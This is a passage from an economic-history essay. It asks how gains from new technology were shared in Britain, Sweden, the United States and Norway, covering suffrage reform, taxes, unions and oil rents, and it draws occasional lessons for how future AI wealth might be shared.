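Britain extended the vote in three main steps. The Reform Act of 1832 gave it to men with fairly valuable property and moved parliamentary seats from nearly empty boroughs to the growing industrial cities. The electorate rose from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The 1867 act added many urban workers, and the 1884 act extended similar rights to the countryside. About 60% of men could then vote in parliamentary elections, but no women could.

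In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite extends the vote because nobody believes its promises to share later. To use invented numbers, suppose a revolution would be worth an average of 3 a year to each poor household, after subtracting the damage it would cause. The elite can afford to pay each household 10 in a year of unrest, and will pay nothing in a calm year. If unrest comes every second year, the payments average 5 a year, and the poor are better off accepting them. If unrest comes one year in ten, the payments average only 1, and the poor are better off revolting unless the elite gives them the vote. The model assumes that the poor are able to revolt, which might not be true after automation.

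Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolution helped pass the 1832 Reform Act. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Britain held one general election just before most of these riots and another just after. The second was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. The rioters had no vote and mostly wanted better wages and work, so their riots were not simply part of the Whig campaign.

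Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared constituencies with similar earlier politics, population, employment and voting rules. Each additional riot within that distance was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. Across all constituencies, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. By the simplest estimate, the riots account for about five points of this increase, and other methods produce effects two to five times as large.

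The riots may have broken out in places that were already turning against the Tories. Aidt and Franck tested this using the fact that unrest spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, where it began. Each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks reduced the Whig share in 1831 by 2.6 points, even after they allowed for links with London. If these places had always leaned towards the Whigs, distance from Sevenoaks and the number of riots should also have predicted the 1830 result, but neither did. Distance could still stand in for some other regional change between the two elections, but the evidence that riots swayed voters is good.

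The evidence that unrest influenced politicians is weaker. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part, and that some members backed reform because their counties would gain seats. Urban violence had some influence, but rural violence had none. The House of Lords later resisted the bill, and the king agreed to appoint enough new lords to pass it only after further unrest in the towns in May 1832.

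The act also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model awkwardly, because the people who had rioted did not get the vote. Its supporters may have hoped to separate the middle classes from the poor, leaving a future revolt without leaders. An elite can evidently respond to a threat by sharing power with just enough people to end it. Rather than redistribute to the poor, the new Parliament made poor relief harsher in 1834, requiring many applicants to enter workhouses.

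Agitation also preceded the acts of 1867 and 1884, but reform organisations and factions within the parties led much of it. The best-known disorder before the 1867 act, in London's Hyde Park, began as a political meeting and turned into a confrontation with the police. Competition between the parties for new voters also helped pass both acts. The 1832 act was made under a credible threat, the 1867 act is a borderline case, and the 1884 act looks mostly peaceful.

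The rise in wages was more peaceful than the extension of the vote. It began without a revolution or a collapse of the state, and the one great war of the period, against Napoleon, had made food more expensive. Employers paid more mainly because investment and new industries increased their demand for workers. Fear of unrest contributed indirectly if the reformed Parliament was more willing to repeal the Corn Laws than the old one would have been.

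Real wages did not begin to grow steadily until about sixty years after 1770, and most men could not vote until 1884. On Allen's figures, labour's share of national income returned to its late-eighteenth-century level only around 1900, then slipped again before 1914. A weaver aged 20 in 1806, when the trade still paid twice the factory wage, would have been 54 in 1840.

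## Sweden, 1900 to 1992

Sweden industrialised about a century after Britain. Average income rose fivefold between 1870 and 1950, and by 1980 few rich countries had more equal incomes. Sweden fought in neither world war and had no revolution, so it is the strongest candidate for a windfall shared peacefully across a whole society.

### Unequal land and unequal votes

*Reconsidering the Role of Farmer Politics in Swedish Democratization* (Bengtsson 2019) disputes the popular idea that modern Swedish equality grew out of an old democracy of independent farmers. The idea has some basis. Bengtsson notes elsewhere that slavery ended around 1300. Many peasants owned their land, and peasants had a voice in parliament from the 1430s. But when Sweden replaced its medieval parliament with two chambers in 1866, only about 20% of men could vote for the second chamber. The figure was 33% in Norway and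 73% in Denmark, and in Bismarck's Germany all men could vote.

Local votes depended on wealth and income. In some rural districts a single landowner or company could outvote everyone else, until a reform in 1900 capped each voter at 5,000 votes or a tenth of the total. According to *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, a handbook of the period, country people had one vote for every tenth of a krona they paid in local tax. A landowner who paid 200 kronor had 2,000 votes, and a neighbour who paid 2 kronor had 20. The handbook calls the system plutocratic but says it worked better than one might expect. Local councils also helped to choose the first chamber of parliament, so the rich had extra weight in national politics too.

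Wealth became less equal among farmers, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.46 in 1750 to 0.73 in 1900, according to Bengtsson and Svensson (2019) in *The wealth of the Swedish peasant farmer class (1750–1900)*. Bengtsson and Kersting (2024) found in *The Social Origins of Democracy and Authoritarianism Reconsidered* that the Swedish countryside was even more unequal than that of Prussia, which was notorious for its great estates. In *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation*, Bengtsson, Molinder and Prado (2026) estimate from 232,000 individual tax returns that the richest tenth received 54% of income nationwide in 1870 and 48% in 1900. In the early twentieth century Sweden was about as unequal as France or the United States.

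### Most of the fall came before the welfare state

Roine and Waldenström calculated top income shares from tax statistics in *Top Incomes in Sweden over the Twentieth Century* (2010). They did the same for wealth (property and financial assets minus debts) in *Wealth Concentration over the Path of Development* (2007).

| Year | Income share, top 10% | Income share, top 1% | Wealth share, top 10% | Wealth share, top 1% |
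|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 (income), 1908 (wealth) | 45.4% | 21.5% | 86.0% | 53.8% |
| 1920 | 35.8% | 13.5% | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| 1930 | 38.4% | 13.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| 1945 | 34.2% | 9.8% | 83.2% | 37.7% |
| 1950 | 30.3% | 7.6% | 77.3% | 32.8% |
| 1966 | 29.6% | 6.4% | 63.2% | 23.4% |
| 1970 | 29.4% | 6.2% | 57.9% | 20.1% |
| 1983 | 22.4% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 17.7% |
| 1992 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 57.7% | 19.5% |

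The income figures are before tax and leave out capital gains. Married couples count as one unit before 1951 and increasingly as two people afterwards, which affects the levels somewhat but not the trend.

About two-thirds of the fall in the top tenth's income share came before 1950, when the welfare state was still small. Nearly all of that early fall was in the share of the top 1%. People between the 90th and 95th percentiles, who lived mainly on wages, received about a tenth of all income throughout the century.

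Between 1912 and 1935 the top 1%'s income share fell by 41%, and lower income from capital accounted for more than half of the fall. One cause was the collapse of the industrialist Ivar Kreuger's empire in 1932. Between 1930 and 1934 the share of national wealth owned by the 1% with the highest incomes dropped from 38% to 26%. Between 1935 and 1951 the top 1%'s income share fell by another 39%, and narrower pay differences contributed almost as much as lower capital income.

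People were also leaving farming, which employed 72% of workers in 1870 and 23% in 1950. Swedish farm incomes were very unequal, whereas the economist Simon Kuznets assumed that farm incomes were low but fairly equal, and so expected a move out of farming to increase inequality at first. In 1870 more than a fifth of Sweden's labour force were hired farm workers, and about another fifth were farmers' wives and grown children who worked unpaid. By 1940 hired farm workers had shrunk to under 10% and unpaid family workers to 5%, while factories and offices had created better-paid jobs.

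Bengtsson and colleagues conclude that this shift accounts for much of the fall in inequality. They divide the fall into its parts without identifying what ultimately caused it, so unions and governments may also have helped. Still, much of the gain reached Swedish workers as it had in late Victorian Britain, through industries that needed them and paid more than their old jobs.

### From mass meetings to national wage agreements

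Swedes without the vote began to organise long before they gained it. Bengtsson (2021), in *The Evolution of Popular Politics in Nineteenth Century Sweden*, describes the mass meetings called *folkmöten* as a training in democracy under an oligarchy. Trade unions formed a national confederation, LO, in 1898, and employers founded their own, SAF, in 1902. In 1906 the employers accepted the right to join a union, and LO accepted the employers' right to hire, fire and direct work. But organisation did not yet give workers much power. A general strike in 1909 ended in defeat, and LO lost about half its members.

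Parliament gave nearly all men the vote for the second chamber in 1909, though richer people kept extra votes in local elections. In December 1918 it agreed to abolish those extra votes and to let women vote, and the first election under universal suffrage followed in 1921. The Social Democrats, the party allied with LO, then led almost every government from 1932 to 1976. At first they needed another party's support, and in 1933 they won that of the Farmers' League by combining aid for farmers with spending on the unemployed. The farmers had only recently stopped following the big estate owners in politics. Bengtsson therefore argues that Social Democracy made the farmers democratic, reversing the usual account.

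Employers and unions took longer to make peace. Sweden in the 1920s lost more working time to strikes and lockouts than almost any other country, and in 1931 soldiers at Ådalen shot and killed five people during a march against strikebreakers. The government threatened to regulate industrial conflict by law. To avoid this, the union confederation LO and the employers' confederation SAF signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden in December 1938. Both sides promised to negotiate before starting a stoppage, to take certain disputes to a joint board, and to limit action that harmed outsiders or essential services. The agreement did not itself set wages or redistribute income or wealth. Unions gained a secure role in bargaining, while owners kept control of their companies and could expect fewer stoppages.

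From 1956 until the early 1980s, LO and SAF regularly negotiated pay for the whole country. LO wanted equal pay for equal work, whatever a particular employer could afford. Two of its economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, had worked out the policy by 1951. If an efficient firm could afford 120 kronor an hour and a weak one only 90, bargaining separately might get their workers 115 and 88. A national wage of 100 would force the weak firm to improve or close, and the state would help its workers retrain and move. The efficient firm could grow and hire them, since it would keep 20 kronor an hour instead of 5. The policy made workers' pay more equal but left more money with the owners of the most successful firms.

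The other part of the system was tax. Marginal rates on high incomes more than doubled between the mid-1930s and 1950 and kept rising until 1980. The revenue paid for pensions, health care, schools and family benefits. The income shares in the table are before tax, so they leave out most of this redistribution, but high taxes seem to have lowered top pre-tax incomes as well. Roine and Waldenström estimate that between 1943 and 1990, a 1% rise in the part of an extra krona that a taxpayer kept was associated with a rise in income share of about 0.3% at the 99th percentile and 0.8% to 0.9% at the 99.99th. They attribute the further fall in top shares during the 1970s to these taxes and to LO's wage policy.

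Pensions also gave ordinary Swedes something close to wealth, although they couldn't sell their future pensions or leave them to their children. In 1978 the richest 1% held 16.6% of wealth excluding pension rights, but 7.8% including them.

### Fear in 1918 and war next door

The years from 1917 to 1920 are the weakest part of the case for peaceful sharing. Food shortages set off riots in 1917, and the Conservatives gave up weighted voting within weeks of the German revolution of November 1918. In January 1919 Trotsky invited Sweden's Left Social Democrats, among other groups, to Moscow, and parliament passed an eight-hour day that year, as Rasmussen and Knutsen's theory would predict. Liberals and Social Democrats, who had governed together since 1917, already wanted both reforms, so fear best explains why their opponents stopped resisting. The 1918 suffrage reform, and probably the eight-hour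 day, therefore count, like Norway's reforms, as concessions to a credible threat.

Fear could directly explain less than half of the fall in the top 1%'s income share between 1912 and 1980, because most of the fall came after 1920. The share fell from 20.9% in 1912 to 13.5% in 1920, and fear almost certainly did not cause all of that decline. Measuring from 1916, when the share was 28.0%, would exaggerate the early fall, because companies made huge wartime profits that year while wages fell. But voters could pass the later reforms peacefully only because a frightened elite had given up its extra votes, so the indirect effect of 1918 may have been much larger.

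Scheidel's point about bystander countries applies to Sweden, which armed itself and conscripted men on a large scale during the Second World War, while a coalition government raised taxes to pay for it. The income data support him only in part. The top 1%'s share of income fell by less than 5% in Sweden between 1941 and 1945, while it fell by between 13% and 43% in France, Britain, the United States and three other countries between 1939 and 1945. Between 1946 and 1951 it fell by 27% in Sweden, far more than in most of those countries.

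This later fall followed sharp increases in taxes on high incomes. Some of these dated from the war, but the Social Democrats passed another large increase in peacetime, by an ordinary parliamentary vote in 1947. The war probably brought high taxes sooner. It is impossible to know whether Sweden would have adopted them without the war, though the party that wanted them had been winning elections since 1932.

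War explains the spread of wealth less well. Wealth began to spread around 1910, when the groups just below the top 1% started to catch up. People between the 90th and 95th percentiles of income more than doubled their share of wealth between 1911 and 1948, although their share of income barely changed. Roine and Waldenström suggest that they may have saved more, but have little direct evidence. After 1950 the gains reached the bottom 90%, mainly because more families owned their homes, often with subsidised loans. In France, by contrast, wealth became more equal mainly because shocks reduced the fortunes of the rich. Waldenström has since argued that homes and pensions did much to spread wealth in other Western countries too.

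### The plan to buy out the owners

By the early 1970s, LO's wage policy was leading unions in the most profitable firms to hold back their wage demands for the sake of equality, and shareholders kept the difference. The policy's designers had foreseen this problem. Higher wages in those firms would have reopened the pay gaps, and higher profit taxes might have cut investment. LO asked Meidner to find another solution, and its congress adopted his plan in 1976.

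Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits and give them to funds run by the unions. The profits would stay in the company to finance investment, but part of the ownership would pass to the funds. Individual workers would receive no shares and could not sell the funds' holdings.

The transfer would have been slow but cumulative. If yearly profits are a fraction *r* of the value of a company's shares, the new issue increases the number of shares by 0.2*r*. After *n* years the original owners' part of the company is

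1 / (1 + 0.2*r*)^*n*.

The funds would own half of a company after 35 years if its profits were 10%, and after 18 years if they were 20%. They would therefore take over the most profitable companies first. This followed from the aim of capturing excess profits, but it also threatened Sweden's most successful owners.

Business opposed Meidner's plan because it would eventually have ended owners' control of their companies, which Saltsjöbaden had preserved. SAF paid for a long campaign against the wage-earner funds, and the non-socialist parties opposed them too. The Social Democrats lost the 1976 election after 44 years in power, though nuclear energy was at least as big an issue. Their leaders had never been enthusiastic about the plan, and over the next few years they and LO rewrote it as a way to raise capital for industry. On 4 October 1983, after the party had returned to office, at least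 75,000 people marched in Stockholm against even this weaker version.

Parliament passed the bill that December. It no longer required companies to issue shares. Instead, they paid a tax on part of their profits and a small payroll levy, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. Each fund had to hold less than 8% of the votes in any listed company, which kept the five together below 40%. Payments into the funds were to stop after 1990. By then the funds owned a few per cent of the stock market and had changed little about how companies behaved. A centre-right government took office after the 1991 election and abolished the funds the following year. Much of their money went to foundations for scientific research.

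Sweden thus taxed high incomes heavily for decades but could not transfer ownership of its companies even slowly. Income tax took part of the gain each year but left the owners in control, and voters could see the pensions and schools it paid for. Meidner's funds would have transferred control to union officials and given workers nothing they could spend or sell. This one failure does not show that every transfer of ownership would fail. A plan that paid people directly might have won more support, which matters for proposals to give the public a stake in AI firms.

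Company ownership remained far more concentrated than income. In 1992 the richest 1% received 5.0% of income before tax and held 19.5% of recorded wealth. The official wealth figures missed most family-owned companies and money hidden abroad. Including rough estimates of both raises the top 1%'s share of wealth to between 25% and 32%.

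## The United States from the New Deal to the computer age

More than 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, while Sweden stayed out of both world wars. The United States also went through two waves of technical change, first electric motors and assembly lines, then computers. Pay gaps narrowed sharply in the 1940s and stayed fairly narrow into the 1970s, then widened again as computers spread.

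*Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820-1940* finds that the lowest-paid production workers in Massachusetts factories gained on the rest between the early 1890s and the late 1930s, mainly because of electrification. Across the whole economy, however, *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco, 2024) finds no lasting decline in pay inequality before the Second World War. The best-paid 1% of employees received between 8% and 10% of all wages throughout 1918–1939.

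### The 1940s

Goldin and Margo (1992), in *The Great Compression*, compared the spread of men's wages before and after the war. In 1940 a man at the 90th percentile earned about 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th. By 1950 the ratio had fallen to 2.9, and by the late 1980s it was back at its 1940 level. Inflation did not cancel the narrowing of the 1940s, because rich and poor families spent their money in similar ways and rising prices affected them about equally, as Frydman and Molloy (2024) found in *A Real Great Compression*.

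Wartime wage controls are an obvious possible cause of the narrowing of pay gaps. From 1943 the National War Labor Board set a "bracket" for each key job in each area, often about 10% below the average wage. Employers could raise wages up to the bracket, but could not raise wages that were already above it. If the bracket was 80 cents an hour, a worker earning 60 cents could get a 20-cent raise, while a worker earning a dollar got nothing as prices rose.

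Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II*, calculated this policy's maximum possible effect by assuming that every employer gave every permitted raise. Within a typical occupation and county, the ratio between high and low pay would have fallen by about 29% from 1939 to 1945. The actual fall from 1939 to 1949 was only about 5%, so most of any such effect disappeared after the controls ended. The 5% figure is uncertain, because up to 30% of the earnings entries in the 1950 census data may be wrong. The brackets also do little to explain why pay differences narrowed between Black and white workers, or between more and less educated ones.

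The controls also did not leave a lasting habit of equal pay. *The Effects of the National War Labor Board on Labor Income Inequality* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2021) found that in places where the brackets had allowed more low-paid workers to get raises, pay at the bottom was relatively more unequal in later decades, until the effect faded after 1970. The study compares places with different brackets, so it could miss an effect of freezing high pay everywhere at once.

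Goldin and Margo attribute some of the compression to the controls but more of it to supply and demand. Employers wanted many more unskilled workers just as the number of educated workers was growing fast. Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco likewise find that most of the compression came from rising wages at the bottom. They also think earlier estimates overstate the fall in inequality by about 30%. Corporate taxes rose steeply from 1938, and many businesses became partnerships to avoid them. Their managers then counted as self-employed, so their high pay disappeared from the wage statistics even though their incomes had not fallen.

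### Unions

War orders stopped in 1945, but pay gaps stayed narrow for a generation. Unions are one possible reason. Nobody could test this well until recently, because the government's main household survey did not ask about union membership before 1973. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) took the missing data from old opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, in which about 980,000 people had said whether anyone in their household belonged to a union.

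Between 11% and 15% of US households had a union member in the late 1930s. The share roughly doubled during World War II and peaked in the early 1950s. From the 1940s to the 1960s, union households were less educated than others and more likely to be non-white. Their incomes were 10% to 20% higher than those of otherwise similar households, and the least educated gained the most. Unions therefore raised the incomes of people who would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution.

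Farber and colleagues then estimated how much of the change in the Gini coefficient unions could explain.

| Method | Share of the fall, 1936–1968 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace union households' incomes with those of similar non-union households | 24% | 10% |
| Compare union membership and inequality nationally over time | 35% | 21% |
| Compare changes among states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

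The top row leaves out any effect on non-union workers, whose employers may have raised pay to keep unions out. The national comparison would include that effect, but also the effect of anything else that rose and fell with union membership, so Farber and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. They found no sign that unions slowed growth in state incomes.

These comparisons could mislead if something else, such as a factory boom, both increased union membership and made pay more equal in the same states. Farber and colleagues therefore used two changes in national policy that affected some states much more than others. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organise, and during the war the government promoted unions in firms with defence contracts. States that gained more members through the Wagner Act's procedures, or received more war contracts, had larger increases in membership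 and larger falls in inequality. They estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in union membership lowered the top tenth's share of income by 6.2 points and raised labour's share by 3.3.

The best evidence that unions themselves helped reduce inequality, and not just the factory jobs created by war contracts, comes from the Korean War. Largely the same states received contracts as in World War II, but the government no longer required firms to accept unions. Neither union membership nor inequality changed more in those states than elsewhere. However, the estimates rest on 47 states, and the result is uncertain when based on the Wagner Act alone. Farber and colleagues also warn against applying results from such an unusual period to other times.

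Congress passed the Wagner Act in peacetime, but violent unrest may have prompted it. The political scientist Michael Goldfield argues that Congress feared radical unions after the violent strikes of 1934. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold instead attribute the act to the large majorities that the Democrats won that November. If Goldfield is right, the act, like Norway's eight-hour day, was a concession to a credible threat.

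### Conscripting wealth

The case that war led to sharing is strongest for taxes. Before 1914, no country's income tax charged high earners more than 10%, according to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Countries that mobilised for the First World War then adopted top rates above 70%. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, attribute this to a demand for equal sacrifice. Poor men had to risk their lives, so people argued that the rich who stayed at home and profited from the war should at least pay for it.

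Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, compared how inheritance tax rates changed over two centuries in countries that did and did not mobilise for war or extend the vote. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation raised the rates, and little evidence for the usual rival explanation, that poor people taxed the rich once they could vote.

*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) points out that comparisons between countries can't show why governments raised tax rates on the rich. Governments at war also need money badly, and the rich have it. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) adds that the rich expect to lose wealth in a war and so resist higher taxes. It argues that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

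American tax history fits the war theory only in part. The top income tax rate reached 77% in 1918, but Congress had cut it to 25% by 1925. It rose to 63% in 1932 and 79% in 1936, when the country was at peace and the government needed revenue during the Depression. The Second World War took it to 94%, but most of the increase since 1925 had come before the United States entered the war. The rate was still above 90% in 1963, though very few people earned enough to pay these rates.

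### The Treaty of Detroit

After the war, unions and employers had to agree without a government board on how to divide the gains from mass production. In the winter of 1945–1946, the United Automobile Workers (UAW) struck General Motors for 113 days, demanding a 30% raise with no increase in car prices. General Motors refused to let the union influence its prices, and the strikers settled for a smaller raise.

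The 1948 and 1950 contracts described in *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* tied pay to the cost of living and to rising productivity. The 1950 agreement, which *Fortune* called the "Treaty of Detroit", also added pensions and health insurance. In return, the union stopped pressing for a say in production and investment. Swedish unions had accepted much the same division of roles at Saltsjöbaden in 1938.

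The productivity clause gave every worker an "annual improvement factor" of 4 cents an hour each year, on top of any rise for inflation. If a worker earned $1.60 an hour and prices rose by 5%, an 8-cent adjustment would keep pace with prices, and the extra 4 cents would bring the wage to $1.72, a real increase of about 2.4%. The 4 cents did not depend on General Motors' productivity that year, so the company kept any larger gain and bore the risk of a smaller one. The flat sum also narrowed pay gaps slightly in percentage terms, because 4 cents is a bigger percentage of a low wage.

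The contract ran until 1955, and within four years of the first agreement the inflation clause had added 26 cents an hour to wages, according to Time's *Wages & Salaries*. Other large employers copied the arrangement, which shaped American bargaining until the 1980s. The arrangement did not require a war, but it depended on a union strong enough to shut down the country's largest manufacturer, and wartime policy had helped build that union.

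The Second World War contributed to mid-century sharing by creating the demand for unskilled workers, spreading union membership and pushing taxes on the rich to their peak. But war seems to have had lasting effects only when unions, schools and tax laws were there to preserve them. The First World War also brought mass mobilisation and very high taxes on the rich. Within a few years of the armistice, union membership had fallen by more than a quarter and Congress was cutting the top rate, and the best-paid 1% took a growing share of wages in the 1920s. The Korean War mobilised millions and did not reduce inequality in the states that supplied it. It is impossible to tell from one country whether those institutions would have grown as strong without the Second World War.

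### Productivity and pay since 1973

American pay has risen far less than productivity since 1980, according to the Economic Policy Institute figures cited earlier. Part of this gap comes from workers falling behind, and part comes from how the institute measures pay.

Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, both then at the institute, estimated what caused the gap between productivity and median pay to grow from 1973 to 2014. Productivity rose by 72%, while the median worker's pay, including benefits such as health insurance, rose by about 9%. Mean pay rose more, by a little over 40%, because it includes the large gains of the highest earners. They attribute roughly three-fifths of the gap to this growing inequality among workers and only about a tenth to a fall in labour's share of income.

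The remaining three-tenths comes from using different price indexes for productivity and pay. Economists adjust productivity for the prices of what businesses produce and pay for the prices of what families buy. Businesses produce computers and machinery, which became much cheaper, while families buy rent and medical care, which did not. Crafts raised the same problem with Allen's figures for industrial Britain. In 2008 the economist Martin Feldstein used one price index for pay and productivity, counted benefits as pay, and found that mean pay had grown about as fast as productivity since 1970.

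Feldstein's measure is right for judging whether employers as a group kept a larger share of what workers produced. The median, adjusted for consumer prices, is better for judging whether a typical worker could buy more. The result also depends on which consumer price measure is used. The government's personal consumption index usually rises a few tenths of a percentage point a year more slowly than the better-known consumer price index. A difference of 0.3 points a year would turn a 9% rise over 41 years into a rise of about 23%.

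Pay growth looks worse if benefits are left out. Benefits rose from about an eighth of total compensation in 1973 to nearly a fifth in 2014, so a worker whose cash wage stood still would have gained roughly 8% in total compensation if their benefits grew as fast as the average. But much of the money went to health insurance, which became more expensive, and low-paid workers often got none from their employers.

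None of these corrections brings median pay anywhere near productivity. But workers still benefit from productivity growth. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that when productivity grew one percentage point faster, median pay grew about 0.7 to 1 point faster, even in the decades after 1973. Median pay fell behind because something else was holding it down at the same time.

Computers are one possible cause of the rise in inequality, because they made educated workers more valuable while the supply of graduates grew more slowly than before. The decline of unions is another, and Farber and colleagues estimate that it explains between a tenth and a fifth of the increase in the Gini coefficient. The minimum wage also lost much of its value to inflation in the 1980s. These causes overlap, so adding up separate estimates would count some of the rise twice.

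Pay gaps narrowed again after 2020. Higher wages for workers without degrees reversed nearly a third of the rise in wage inequality since 1980, according to AEI's *A Side Effect of the Booming Job Market*. *The Unexpected Compression* attributes this to competition among employers, since young workers without degrees gained most when they moved to better-paying jobs. The pandemic, unlike the Black Death, did not raise wages by killing a large part of the workforce. *The recent compression of US wage inequality* (2025) attributes more of the narrowing to emergency government policies and doubts that a tight labour market would keep narrowing pay gaps in the long run.

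### How much went to the top 1%

Wages leave out most of what the very rich receive, so economists also estimate how all national income is divided. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman put the top 1%'s share before tax at about 12% in the early 1980s and 20% in 2014. The bottom half's average income before tax and benefits hardly grew over those years. Gerald Auten of the US Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation used many of the same tax records but found a top share of about 14% in the 2010s. After taxes and benefits, they found that the top share had changed little since the early 1960s.

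Much of the disagreement is about income that never appears on a tax return. National income includes an estimate of what people hide from the tax authorities, and researchers must decide who earned it. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assumed that people hide income roughly in proportion to what they report, which assigns much of it to the rich. Auten and Splinter relied on random audits, which find a lot of hidden income among people who report little. Piketty and his co-authors replied that this assigns too little to the top, and audits tend to miss more elaborate ways of hiding money.

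The after-tax figures also depend on how researchers assign the benefits of public spending on things like defence and roads. Assigning them in proportion to income leaves measured inequality unchanged. Auten and Splinter divided part of this spending equally per person, which makes the distribution look more equal.

Tax reform also distorts the data on top incomes. After Congress cut personal tax rates in 1986, many owners moved their profits out of ordinary corporations and into businesses whose income appears on personal returns. The recorded incomes of the rich jumped, partly because their returns now included these profits. This was the reverse of what happened in the 1940s, and both teams try to correct for it. They agree that the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income has risen since 1980, but Auten and Splinter find a rise roughly half as large.

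### What innovators keep

The top 1% gained a lot in the computer age, but William Nordhaus estimated that inventors and their investors kept very little of the value of new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He used the relationship between productivity and profits to estimate how much innovators earned from innovation itself, beyond the normal return on the money invested. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports his estimate as 2.2% of the total value.

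Two numbers produce this low figure. Innovators initially captured about 7% of the gain, because competitors and cheaper alternatives limited what they could charge. That extra profit then faded by about 20% a year as others copied them, while customers went on benefiting. In a simplified version, if innovators start with a fraction α of the gain, their profits fade at a rate λ, and people discount future money at a rate *r*, the innovators' share of the total value is

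α × *r* / (*r* + λ).

With α at 7%, λ at 20% and *r* at 9%, the share is 2.2%. If the profits never faded, innovators would keep the full 7%.

Investors in the late 1990s seem to have expected far more. Nordhaus calculated that if internet and computer companies could keep 90% of the value they created, a plausible burst of productivity would justify adding about $6 trillion to their worth. The total value of their shares rose by nearly that much between 1995 and 2000, then crashed.

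The 2.2% is a model-based average over half a century. It includes many small improvements that anyone could copy, and it hides the few companies that kept much more. The data also end before online platforms and smartphones made some firms dominant, so they can't show whether AI companies will keep as little. Even a small share can make an owner extremely rich, since 2.2% of an innovation worth $1 trillion is $22 billion.

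Employees of innovative firms get some of the money that does stay inside the firm. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2018) linked patent applications to the tax records of American firms and their workers. They focused on patents that looked valuable in advance, and compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. If the two groups were otherwise similar, any later difference in pay came from winning the patent.

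Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar that a patent brought in, and those employed since the year of the application received about twice that share. A patent is a legal barrier to competition, so these firms had unusually large profits to share, but the gains still went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the earnings distribution. The pay of new recruits did not change. Kline and colleagues think that firms were paying to keep experienced workers who would be expensive to replace.

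This helps explain how Americans could benefit greatly as buyers while pay became more unequal. Suppose one worker earns $20 an hour and another earns $60, and new technology lets each dollar buy 10% more of everything they buy. Their wages are now worth $22 and $66, and the second is still three times the first. If computers also make the second worker's skills more valuable and raise that wage by another 20%, it is worth about $79, or 3.6 times the first. Competition has passed on the savings, as Nordhaus's estimate suggests, and the lower-paid worker is 10% better off, but the gap between the two has grown from $40 to $57.

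## Oil under elected governments: Norway, Britain and Alaska

Rivals copied most American inventions within a few years, so buyers got nearly all of the gain. But nobody could copy the oil fields that companies found at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska in 1968, at Ekofisk in the Norwegian North Sea in 1969 and at Forties in the British sector in 1970. The oil sold at a world price well above what most of it cost to produce, and elected politicians decided who would get the difference. No revolution, mobilisation or credible threat forced their decision. The 1973 Middle East war and the accompanying embargo quadrupled the oil price, which increased the windfall but did not settle who should get it.

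| | Norway | Britain | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the oil in law | The state, since 1963 | The Crown, since 1964 offshore | The state of Alaska, on land it received after statehood in 1959 |
| How the public collects | A 78% profit tax, direct stakes in fields and a state company | Profit taxes at rates that changed often | Royalties and taxes, with at least a quarter of royalties saved |
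| Who receives the money | Residents now and later, through the state budget | Taxpayers and users of public services at the time | Residents, through the state budget and an equal yearly payment |

### Norway claims the seabed

Norway's government claimed the seabed and everything under it in May 1963, before anyone had drilled there, and parliament wrote the claim into law a month later. Companies could apply for licences to search and produce, but the state owned the oil in the ground. Norway therefore avoided the fight that defeated Meidner's plan in Sweden, where unions tried to take shares in companies that already had owners. Plans to copy Norway's fund for AI face the same problem as Meidner's, because private companies already own the leading models.

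In June 1971, as Ekofisk began producing, parliament adopted ten principles that Norwegians later nicknamed the oil commandments. These included national control of everything on the continental shelf, a state oil company, and a general rule that oil be brought ashore in Norway. Parliament founded the company, Statoil (now Equinor), a year later without a dissenting vote. Norway added a heavy special tax on oil profits in 1975, after prices had jumped, and companies that had taken their licences on easier terms objected.

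The combined rate has been 78% since 1992. A company today pays the ordinary 22% tax on its profits and then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains. The state takes 22 and then 56 from a profit of 100.

The state also bears 78% of the costs, because companies deduct them from their taxable profits, so such a high tax rate need not drive investors away. Suppose a field costs 100 to develop and brings in 150. If the company can deduct the cost at once, it invests 22 after tax relief and keeps 33 of the income, a return of 50%, the same as it would have earned with no tax. The actual rules only approximate this, but they let Norway take most of the rent and still attract foreign oil companies. The state also owns direct stakes in many fields and two-thirds of Equinor.

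### The fund

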